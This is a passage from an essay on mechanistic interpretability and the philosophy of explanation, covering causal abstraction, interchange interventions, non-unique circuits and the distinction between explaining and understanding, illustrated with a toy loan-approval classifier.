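Together, these translations turn a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call this overall translation τ, and let ω(i) be the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every i that has a counterpart,

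τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. *Exact transformation*, a weaker relation, requires only this agreement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the agreement alone doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. The groups in the alignment show this.

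In practice, researchers mostly use *interchange interventions*, which copy a value from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a *source* input and record the values of one group.
2. Run it on a *base* input, but overwrite that group with the recorded values.
3. Do the same in the algorithm, with the variable aligned to that group.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The lender's scorecard passes this test for circuit A if it adds the points for income and debt before it adds those for the guarantor. The subtotal then corresponds to h, with a subtotal of 2 translated as h = 1 and a subtotal of 0 or 1 as h = 0. For example, if the source is (1,1,0) and the base is (0,0,0), the scorecard copies a subtotal of 2, circuit A copies h = 1, and both approve. The outputs agree for all 64 pairs of source and base that the eight applicants can form, because after the copying each program approves exactly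 when either the source has both a steady income and low debt or the base has a guarantor.

So the scorecard implements circuit A, although it contains no "and" gate. The translation treats subtotals of 0 and 1 as the same, which Geiger and colleagues call a *value merge*. They relate it to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, the lender's decision is the same whether the subtotal is 0 or 1.

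The lookup table doesn't implement circuit A, because it has no intermediate values to align with h. The definition therefore distinguishes programs that all the earlier definitions treated alike.

### Why circuit B fails the test

Circuit B does not implement the algorithm in circuit A under the map that aligns h with the pair (p, q). A counterexample uses (0,0,1) as the source and (0,0,0) as the base. In B, the source run gives p = 1 and q = 1, and copying both values into the base run makes the output 1. In A, the source run gives h = 0 because the applicant has neither a steady income nor low debt, and copying this value into the base run leaves the output at 0. The map requires these two outputs to match.

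No other translation of the pair (p,q) would work, because B has the hidden values (1,1) for both (0,0,1) and (1,1,0), but h is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Geiger and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever two inputs produce the same intermediate state, and that the abstraction then doesn't hold. Aligning h with p alone doesn't work either, because copying p from (1,0,0) into a run on (0,1,0) makes B approve, while A refuses. By symmetry, aligning h with q alone also fails. Circuit A doesn't implement B's algorithm either, since p and q would each need their own group and A has only one intermediate value.

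Real networks rarely pass such tests perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also use a score, the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of interchange interventions on which the two outputs agree. For circuit B, the score is 40/64 when h is aligned with both p and q, and 44/64 (69%) when it is aligned with p alone. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If we copied nothing into B, its output would match A's more often, in 52 of the 64 cases (81%), because most swaps don't change A's output.

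If the source and the base are always the same input, the score is just the agreement between the network's outputs and the algorithm's, and B gets 100%. The test also reduces to comparing behaviour if the algorithm has an input and an output with nothing in between. Geiger and colleagues fit LIME into their framework this way.

A further extension is important for neural networks, which often spread a concept over many units. In an example from the same paper, a network has two hidden units that store x1 and x2 after rotating them by 20 degrees, so the input (1,0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34). Neither unit holds x1 on its own, so copying one unit's value from another run would mix up the two features. Geiger and colleagues instead undo the rotation, copy the value of x1, and rotate back, which they call a *distributed* interchange intervention. Researchers usually don't know the right rotation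 in advance, so they train one with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network has only one correct description at this level of detail, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. They call explanations *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if only one explanation meets the criteria for validity.

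Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which they trained to compute exclusive or (XOR). They tried two strategies. The first, which they call where-then-what, is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right outputs after the rest is deleted, and then interpret each unit in it as a logic gate. The second, what-then-where, is to start with an algorithm and search the network for groups of units that pass the interchange test.

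The first strategy produced 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. The second strategy, tested on only two of the 56 listed XOR algorithms, found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each of the two. Most of these explanations are incompatible, in that they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

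There are many interpretations because a unit can have more than two levels of activation, and one can divide the levels into 0s and 1s in different places. In the lender's scorecard, for example, the subtotal for income and debt is 0, 1 or 2. It represents "and" if only 2 is treated as a 1, and "or" if both 1 and 2 are. The next step rules out "or", because (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) would have the same value and the same lack of a guarantor but get different decisions. In the XOR network, many alternative interpretations remained possible.

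Redundancy can give a program more than one circuit. Suppose the lender's program runs circuits A and B side by side and approves an applicant if either of them does. If we delete B, what remains still makes every decision correctly, and the same is true if we delete A. The program therefore has at least two perfect circuits with different internal logic. The interchange test is stricter. If we copy h from (0,0,0) into a run on (1,1,0), algorithm A predicts a refusal, but the program approves because the B half still does. Copying p and q instead also fails, because the A half still approves. The program runs both circuits, but the deletion test can't distinguish this from running only one.

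The numbers are high partly because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But Méloux and colleagues also skipped many candidates in their larger experiments, where they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. As the hidden layers in those experiments grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

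Tiny networks trained on logic gates may be unusual, so a larger example is useful. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with 784 inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in the whole network, but its last few layers contained 3,209. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 as well.

Later work suggests that language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their values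 with values from other runs, even for the same neurons.

### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic problem. A distributed alignment first transforms a network's hidden state into new variables. Researchers normally use a rotation or something similar, but the definition allows any reversible transformation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, the algorithm always passes the interchange test if

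- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can,
- no two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer,
- every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output,
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and
- the network computes the same function as the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second condition almost surely holds even for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

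Circuit B doesn't meet the second condition, since (0,0,1) and (1,1,0) both lead to (1,1), but a slightly larger version, B′, does. B′ computes p and q as before, and its hidden layer also stores x1, x2, x3 and a spare bit r that is always 0. The output is still p ∧ q, and no later step uses the other four bits. We can make B′ "implement" circuit A by choosing a transformation that maps each hidden state to a value of h together with a stored application.

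In an ordinary hidden state, h equals x1 ∧ x2 for the stored application, but after a swap it may not. For example, copying h from (1,1,0) into a run on (0,0,0) gives h = 1 with the stored application (0,0,0). No real applicant produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. We choose the one with the same stored application, r = 1, and p and q both equal to the output that A would give, which is 1 here. We do the same for every other mismatch, then pair the remaining states arbitrarily so that the transformation is reversible.

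With this alignment, B′ agrees with circuit A on all 64 interchange interventions. But nothing in B′ computes x1 ∧ x2. We computed it ourselves, along with A's outputs, and built the results into the transformation. The general theorem holds for a similar reason. If the hidden state preserves the whole input, the transformation can calculate any value the algorithm would have had and send each impossible combination to a hidden state with the required output.

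The theorem shows only that a suitable transformation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one can learn it from data. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to detect when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With a linear transformation, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the first layers well and the third much worse, as in earlier work. With a more flexible, non-linear transformation, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the conclusion that the network stores the two comparisons in its early layers depends on restricting the transformation to linear ones. Even untrained networks with random weights scored over 80% with the non-linear transformation.

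They also used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the right name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. For the largest model, a sufficiently flexible transformation scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000.

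These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer scored only about 50% with every transformation tested. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their transformations were not flexible enough for it. So an alignment exists for almost any algorithm, but researchers can't necessarily find it.

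### Restricting the alignment

One reply is to allow only simple transformations. If h has to align with actual hidden bits, B′ fails just as B did, because p and q are the only bits that affect the output. Requiring linear transformations is less strict, and many researchers accept this because they believe networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. In the experiment with names, linear transformations came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's accuracy.

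This reply needs evidence that the restriction matches how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store those sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It also reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pre-trained large language model. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the linear maps they often fit from brain activity to models, which some call too permissive and others too restrictive.

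Even linear transformations can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

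Researchers can also restrict alignments by testing whether they generalise. The transformation for B′ is a list of cases, and knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. The learned transformations worked on unseen test data, but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A transformation that identified where the model represents the order of names should not depend on which names are used. Requiring generalisation seems better than requiring linearity because it assumes nothing about how networks store information, though researchers must judge which new cases are fair tests.

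*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes the related suggestion that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. An alignment that also fits a network with random weights would fail such a test, much as circuit B's score of 69% is unimpressive next to the 81% for copying nothing. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number.

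None of these restrictions guarantees a unique explanation. The 159 alignments in the XOR network used actual groups of units, with no transformation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They think it would help to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. This requirement would rule out both partial descriptions of the program that runs A and B together.

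### Accepting several explanations

The other reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example, and allow that an explanation might only need to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. They cite a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that its interventions may activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

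Many philosophers accept several explanations of one phenomenon when each has a different purpose or level of detail. This view is sensible, but it doesn't fully address the XOR result, where every explanation had the same purpose and criteria. Accepting all of those explanations also requires the claim that their remaining differences don't matter for that purpose.

Whether they matter depends on the purpose. The refused applicant can use either circuit A or circuit B to work out what would get her a loan, since both give the right answer for every applicant. The engineer who has to remove guarantors from the program can't treat the circuits as interchangeable. Suppose the program runs both side by side, and the engineer knows only that circuit A reproduces all its decisions. If she disconnects x3 in the A half, no decision changes, because the B half still approves everyone with a guarantor.

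The same problem arises if a company submits a circuit to an auditor as evidence of how its model works. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies how such evidence can depend on defensible choices in the analysis. Its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the auditor's conclusion could depend on which one the company happened to find. It is therefore reasonable to accept several explanations only if someone has checked that they agree about the intervention or decision that matters.

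### The cost of finding a circuit

Even with perfect criteria, researchers would have to find the circuits. The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to keep some and delete the rest, and a computer can try them all. The network for zeros and ones has 117,141 connections, which gives far too many combinations to try.

There are strong limits on how far a cleverer search could avoid this. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham formalised many questions that researchers ask about circuits in multilayer networks and proved that many are intractable under standard assumptions. Many remain intractable even if one assumes that certain features of the network or circuit are small, or accepts an approximate answer. Some more modest questions are tractable and still useful.

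Checking whether a proposed circuit matches the full network on all possible inputs can be hard even when the circuit is very simple. If the circuit refuses everybody, for example, we have to find out whether the network ever approves anyone, which is already a hard problem for neural networks. Researchers usually compare the two on a sample of inputs instead, but a circuit that matches on the sample may differ elsewhere.

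Researchers also avoid the search through combinations by testing components one at a time and keeping those that affect the output. This shortcut can fail when components are redundant. In the program that runs A and B side by side, removing any single gate except the final one leaves every decision unchanged, because the other circuit still works. A researcher who kept only the gates that matter individually would discard both circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

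Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. The team previously aimed mainly to fully understand networks' mechanisms.

Understanding a network's mechanisms may also be easier than researchers have feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If this holds generally, researchers would have a good reason to align algorithms with individual neurons, which would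 exclude the contrived transformations that made B′ pass. Explanations would still not be unique, because a program can contain two perfect circuits even when every gate is easy to understand.

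## The objection that explaining is not the same as understanding

A person can receive a fully correct description of a classifier's steps and still not understand it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that machine-learning researchers overlook this because they treat *explainable*, *understandable* and *interpretable* as synonyms. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), for example, uses the three terms interchangeably. Erasmus and colleagues think that every neural network, however large, already has explanations, but that people lack understanding of them. On their view, the purpose of interpretation is to turn an explanation people can't follow into one they can.

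### Four accounts of explanation

Their main example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. In tests on another 8,977, it agreed with experts 77% of the time on which of four categories the tissue belonged in. In a clinic, agreement was 90%.

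Erasmus and colleagues take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and argue that each applies to this network as it would to anything else in science.

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the *deductive-nomological* account, in which we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law or resembles one. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. To explain why a neural network classified a mammogram as dense, we list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic.

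On the *inductive-statistical* account, the premises only make the event more probable. A mutated BRCA1 gene helps explain a patient's breast cancer because it raises the probability of cancer. Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to the network's accuracy, not to single classifications. Given the training procedure and images, the network was likely to mostly agree with experts.

The other two accounts concern causes. On Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account, we explain an event by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it, as when two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel. In the network, the processes are the operations of each layer and the interactions are the signals between units. The *new mechanists* explain something by identifying the parts and activities that produce it regularly and without gaps, as biology textbooks do with diagrams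 of protein synthesis. The network's parts are its units and layers, and their activity is signalling. Erasmus and colleagues see no need to describe the computer's circuits as well unless the hardware affects the classification.

Several of the formal definitions closely resemble these accounts. The sufficient reason {x2, x3} for refusing the applicant (1,0,0) is that the applicant has high debt and no guarantor. It becomes a deductive-nomological explanation once we add the rule that the lender refuses everyone with high debt and no guarantor. A δ-sufficient reason works the same way, but with a statistical rule. A causal abstraction is much like a mechanist explanation, but with an exact test of whether the parts behave as described.

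### Complexity and irrelevance

Erasmus and colleagues argue that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, a claim they call the *indefeasibility thesis*. In a deductive explanation, a conclusion follows from a law and some facts. If we replace the law with a hundred detailed laws that together entail it, the conclusion still follows, so we still have an explanation, though perhaps a worse one. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understanding.

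The argument works for deduction, but only because very poor explanations satisfy the deductive account. In a well-known example, someone explains that some salt dissolved because it was hexed and hexed salt always dissolves. Similarly, the lender refuses everybody with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor. The refusal of (1,0,0) follows from this rule, but the steady income had nothing to do with the refusal. Erasmus and colleagues grant that irrelevant premises may make an explanation markedly worse, but deny that such premises disqualify it. The definition of a minimal sufficient reason is stricter, because it excludes the steady income.

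The thesis is less secure for statistical explanations. Suppose one applicant in ten has a guarantor, half have a steady income, half have low debt, and the three features are independent. The lender then refuses 67.5% of all applicants and 75% of those without a guarantor, so the lack of a guarantor helps explain a refusal. A longer explanation might add that the applicant has a steady income, which is also true and relevant. As with δ-sufficient reasons, the extra fact lowers the probability of refusal, in this case to 50%, below the average for all applicants. Erasmus and colleagues hold that information can't explain an event if it lowers the event's probability, so the longer explanation fails by their own standard. They can reply that the refusal is still explainable, since adding that the applicant has high debt raises the probability to 100%. This defends the claim that complex phenomena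 are explainable, but not the stronger claim that added complexity never stops an explanation from being one.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that the four accounts leave out an influential fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationism, on which the thesis is false. As Khalifa describes it in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Kitcher's idea is that a derivation explains something when it is an instance of a general pattern that also covers many other things, and that the best explanations derive as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The lender's formula does better by this standard than the lookup table because all eight decisions follow from the formula, while the table needs a separate row for each. An explanation could therefore gain so many special cases that it no longer unified anything.

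Erasmus and Brunet reply that neural networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy unificationists too. They have a point, since a network produces all its outputs by repeating a few simple operations. But the operations depend on millions of particular numbers, and it's unclear how much unity remains once we include those numbers.

### Does a list of weights explain anything?

A standard network with 18 layers of this type has about 11 million weights. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) denies that examining them all would explain a particular decision. Traditional explanations have to be true, and Páez argues that researchers lack the access needed to find true ones, partly because many networks involve randomness. But the randomness is mostly in the training. A trained classifier typically gives the same output for the same image,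 and anyone with the file can read every weight. Erasmus and colleagues are therefore right that the premises for a deduction are available.

With the list and a computer, its owner can also work out what the network would have done if any pixel had been darker. But the list doesn't show which few weights made the difference, whether the network responded to the tissue or to a mark at the edge of the film, or what the images the network classifies as dense have in common. The list explains a classification in roughly the way the fifth row of the lookup table explains the refusal of (1,0,0). Erasmus and colleagues admit that readers may think their account accepts too many bad explanations.

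Some philosophers have an *ontic* conception of explanations, as things in the world rather than descriptions of them. On a strong version of this view, a network has an explanation simply because it exists. This would make it even easier to argue that networks are explainable, but Erasmus and colleagues decline to use it because, they say, this isn't what people want when they ask for explainable AI.

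*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as requiring explanations that are ontic, causal-mechanistic, falsifiable and about the model itself. It treats human understanding separately, in its *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. This separates the two questions well, because the conjecture could be false without making any of the explanations incorrect.

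### Interpretation as a step between explanations

Erasmus and colleagues find broad agreement among recent philosophers that understanding requires a person to have an explanation and to meet some further condition that doesn't depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about this condition. Michael Strevens requires the person to "grasp" a correct explanation, which is a psychological state. Henk de Regt requires a theory that is intelligible to the person, who must be able to recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. On any of these views, one person may understand an explanation that another does not, and complexity can hinder understanding. People can therefore explain things they don't understand.

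On this account, interpreting an explanation means producing a more understandable explanation from it. A network is interpretable if somebody can do this. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations in three ways, which we can illustrate by starting from the lender's scorecard.

- A *total* interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the statement of what it explains. Replacing "x2 = 0" with "high debt" throughout is total if the decision to be explained was also stated in symbols. A *partial* interpretation explains the same thing with new premises or new reasoning, for example by deriving the same refusal from the formula instead of the points.
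- One explanation is *local* relative to another if it covers only some of the same cases. The rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low" is local relative to the scorecard if we apply it only to applicants without a guarantor. The scorecard is *global* by comparison.
- An *approximate* interpretation resembles the original by some measure, as the guarantor rule does by agreeing with the scorecard on seven of the eight applicants. An *isomorphic* one matches it exactly in more familiar terms, as the formula does if we compare only outputs.

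LIME's surrogates are local and approximate. Researchers can also *distil* a whole network into a decision tree by training the tree on the network's outputs. Erasmus and colleagues note that distilling a useful network tends to produce a very large tree, and that pruning the tree makes it less accurate. Even a surrogate that matches the network exactly doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person may understand a sentence in English but not its translation.

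The classification is useful, but the definition depends on the phrase "more understandable", which Erasmus and colleagues do not define. They acknowledge that nobody can assess an interpretation without first deciding which features of explanations provide understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise left "understandable terms" undefined.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also find the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if explanations were already available. They usually don't have an explanation that they want to interpret, because they want to understand the model. LIME supports this objection because it needs only a program's outputs. It works even when the weights are secret, in which case its users have no original explanation to improve.

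### Must an explanation suit its audience?

Pragmatists such as Peter Achinstein and Bas van Fraassen object that traditional accounts of explanation ignore the audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts a *correct* answer to a question with a *good* answer for a particular audience. It argues that explainable AI needs good answers, since an explanation its users can't understand is pointless. It also notes that a pragmatic theory must avoid becoming merely subjective.

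*In Terms of Explainability* includes the audience in its formal definition of an explanation, which is a piece of information that helps a representative R of a target group understand an *explanandum* X, in a context C and with a goal θ. By this definition, a letter that reads "high debt, no guarantor" is an explanation for a new applicant but not for the loan officer who wrote the rule, because she learns nothing from it. The lender also can't be sure that the letter is an explanation until a suitable representative has read it.

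Erasmus and colleagues give three replies to the pragmatists. First, researchers can already choose whichever traditional account suits their aims. Second, pragmatists keep the structure of those accounts and only add conditions. Third, and most importantly, separating explanation from understanding lets us identify the problem with complex networks, which is that their explanations are correct but hard to understand.

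That last reply is convincing for engineers, who need to know whether a description of a program is correct before they worry about who can read it, but less so for the refused applicant. If the law entitled her to an explanation in the sense that Erasmus and colleagues defend, a lender with a neural network could comply by sending her 11 million numbers. A legal right to an explanation therefore has to include some condition about the recipient, even if the philosophical concept doesn't.

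### Understanding without an explanation

The claim that nobody can understand what they can't explain is also open to dispute. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote about simulatability) argued that people can gain the benefits of an explanation in other ways. Khalifa's paper responds to several of his examples:

- A person watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, without being able to put it into words.
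- A scientist becomes an expert at using a complicated machine and acquires causal knowledge that she can't articulate.
- Galileo shows that heavier objects can't fall faster than lighter ones. If they did, tying a light object to a heavy one should both slow the heavy one down and, by adding weight, speed it up. The contradiction shows that acceleration must be independent of mass, but not what causes it.
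- The boxer Baker has agreed to lose to Able in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Someone who knows only about the agreement still understands something about why Able won.

Similarly, a broker who has submitted hundreds of applications to the lender's classifier may know what to change in each one, yet be unable to state the rule. The rule list's approval of (1,1,1) resembles the boxing match. The list checks for a guarantor first, so it approves this applicant because of the guarantor and never reaches income or debt. But {x1, x2} is also a minimal sufficient reason, since the list would have approved the applicant on those grounds even without a guarantor. A person who knows only this reason understands that the approval was bound to happen, but not what produced it.

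Khalifa accepts that people in such examples have some understanding, but argues that a good and correct explanation would always give them more. Someone who knows about both the agreement and the punch understands the result of the fight better than someone who knows only about the agreement. Khalifa therefore treats explanation as the ideal by which we should judge other kinds of understanding. This is plausible, but it doesn't support Erasmus and colleagues' claim. If explanation is only the ideal, a person can understand a classifier to some degree without an explanation of it.

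Páez goes further and concludes that researchers should aim for understanding directly. Páez compares simple models of black boxes to a subway map, which distorts distances and the positions of tunnels but helps passengers understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right.

### Defining interpretability by understanding

Páez distinguishes *understanding-why*, which concerns a single fact, such as one decision, from *objectual understanding*, which concerns a whole system and how its parts depend on one another. A person who knows only that greenhouse gases cause global warming doesn't really understand why the earth is warming, because they can't say what would happen if a large volcano erupted or if human activity stopped. Similarly, an applicant who hears only "we refused you because of your debt" doesn't really understand the refusal if she can't tell whether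 a guarantor would have helped. Páez concludes that understanding a decision requires some objectual understanding of the model.

Páez contrasts both with *functional* understanding, which covers a system's purpose and the relation between its inputs and outputs. Páez thinks methods like LIME provide only this kind, because users who change inputs and watch the results are generalising from a few cases. The patterns may not hold for future data, and they can't settle who is responsible for a harmful decision. But the simple models that Páez prefers usually have the same limitation, since a tree trained on a network's outputs reveals no more about the network's internal logic than LIME does. And some definitions that concern only inputs and outputs involve no guesswork, since a sufficient reason holds for every input.

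Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses understanding to define all the main terms. A model is *interpretable*, or equivalently *transparent*, to a stakeholder if that person can understand it sufficiently well. It is *explainable* if it comes with a method whose explanations put the stakeholder in a position to understand its decisions. For Fleisher, a person has understanding if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causal patterns. This condition has the advantage that researchers can test for abilities.

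Fleisher uses these definitions to answer what he calls the *rationalization objection*, which resembles Rudin's case against surrogates. Boris Babic and colleagues, who share Rudin's doubts, say that surrogates give only "ersatz understanding". Like Sullivan, Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent their targets. Students who learn Newton's mechanics understand something about why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false. LIME can also reveal real faults, as when it showed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow in the background.

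The comparison with science is limited because scientists often know where their idealisations fail. Beisbart and Räz report Jonathan Kvanvig's point that researchers can use a false model without holding false beliefs, provided they know how the model is wrong. A refused applicant who receives only the guarantor rule is not told where it fails.

Beisbart and Räz would treat *explainability* and *interpretability* as the same and define both in terms of understanding. This seems to create a dilemma, since accounts of neural networks are either too complicated to use or too simple to be true. They suggest requiring explanations to be true but allowing people to gain some understanding from false models in the meantime. They admit that this won't satisfy philosophers who equate understanding with knowing an explanation.

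*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* likewise defines explainability as a process that produces understanding in a chosen audience. People reach that understanding by applying reasoning and background knowledge to *transparent insights* into a system. Transparency alone isn't enough, as the paper illustrates with decision trees of different sizes.

All these definitions avoid confusing explanation with understanding, but they are only as clear as the account of understanding they rely on. Beisbart and Räz warn against relying on people's feeling that they understand, because hindsight and overconfidence distort it. They suggest looking at abilities instead, such as correctly inferring what would have happened in other circumstances.

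### Mechanism and meaning

Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation differently in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report uses research in experimental psychology to argue that the two are distinct mental representations, which people form in parallel. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation is a *gist*, a simple representation of what the output means for a person's goals.

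For example, the explanation for a car's "check engine" light might be that the car's software has detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A forecast that gives a 6.1342% chance of rain might mean "essentially no chance of rain" to somebody deciding whether to go to the beach. For the refused applicant, the explanation is that she scored one point and needed two, and the interpretation might be that she should pay off her debt before applying again.

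This nearly reverses the usage of Gambhir and colleagues, who connect interpretability with a model's inner workings. It also differs from Erasmus and colleagues' account, in which an interpretation is always another explanation. "Take the car to a mechanic" doesn't explain why the light came on. Broniatowski's distinction is useful because people often need to know what to do rather than how the program works. But advice can be easy to follow and still be wrong about the mechanism, so somebody has to check it against an explanation.

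Broniatowski also finds that people differ systematically in whether they prefer to decide from detailed explanations or from gists, and concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different users. A single limit on the number of rules would not do this.

### Do the practical aims need a definition?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that AI needs to be interpretable. As Pedeferri (2021) recounts in *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that the term doesn't specify whether people should understand an output, the process behind it or the justification for it. Tracing the causes of an output doesn't justify it, just as people don't give reasons for an answer by describing how their neurons fired. More importantly, she argues, people want interpretability as a means to other things, such as fairness and reliability, so researchers should pursue those directly. A regulator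 who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare how often it refuses applicants from different groups without deciding what *interpretable* means.

Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be valuable in itself, or useful for many purposes, as money is. Money is important even though people want it mainly for what it buys. This is a fair answer to the charge that interpretability is only a means, but it doesn't address the charge that the word is unclear. Krishnan's argument on that second charge does not affect most of the formal definitions in this field. For example, the refused applicant can use a contrastive reason to decide what to change, whether or not anyone calls the lender's classifier interpretable.

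*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) takes a position between the two. It proposes that developers write down who needs to understand what, why, how deeply, with what help, and what would count as evidence that they understand it. An engineer fixing a program might show understanding by locating a fault and justifying the repair with logs and tests. The refused applicant might show it by reading the letter and naming a change that would get her the loan. These requirements can conflict, because an explanation good enough for a quick correction may leave out connections that a curious reader wants.

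### Reasons given after the fact

The law often requires explanations to give the actual grounds for a decision. Under the US regulation that Broniatowski cites, a creditor who refuses an application must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A 2022 Canadian bill would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that current methods for explaining black boxes can't meet such demands because their explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. Such explanations therefore can't reliably guide people's actions, reveal the real reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame.

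The three complaints don't apply equally to every formal definition. Minimal sufficient reasons are often not unique, but Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason solves this by listing them all, which makes the explanation longer. An explanation isn't defective merely because it comes after the decision. If the lender adds up the applicant's points again after refusing her, the total is as accurate as it was before.

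A bigger problem is that a correct explanation may not be sincere. The rule list approved (1,1,1) because of the guarantor. A letter crediting her income and low debt would be correct that these guarantee approval, but it would not give the factors the program considered. Any definition based only on inputs and outputs allows such letters. Causal abstraction does better because it concerns the program's steps, although researchers may find several algorithms that fit the same network.

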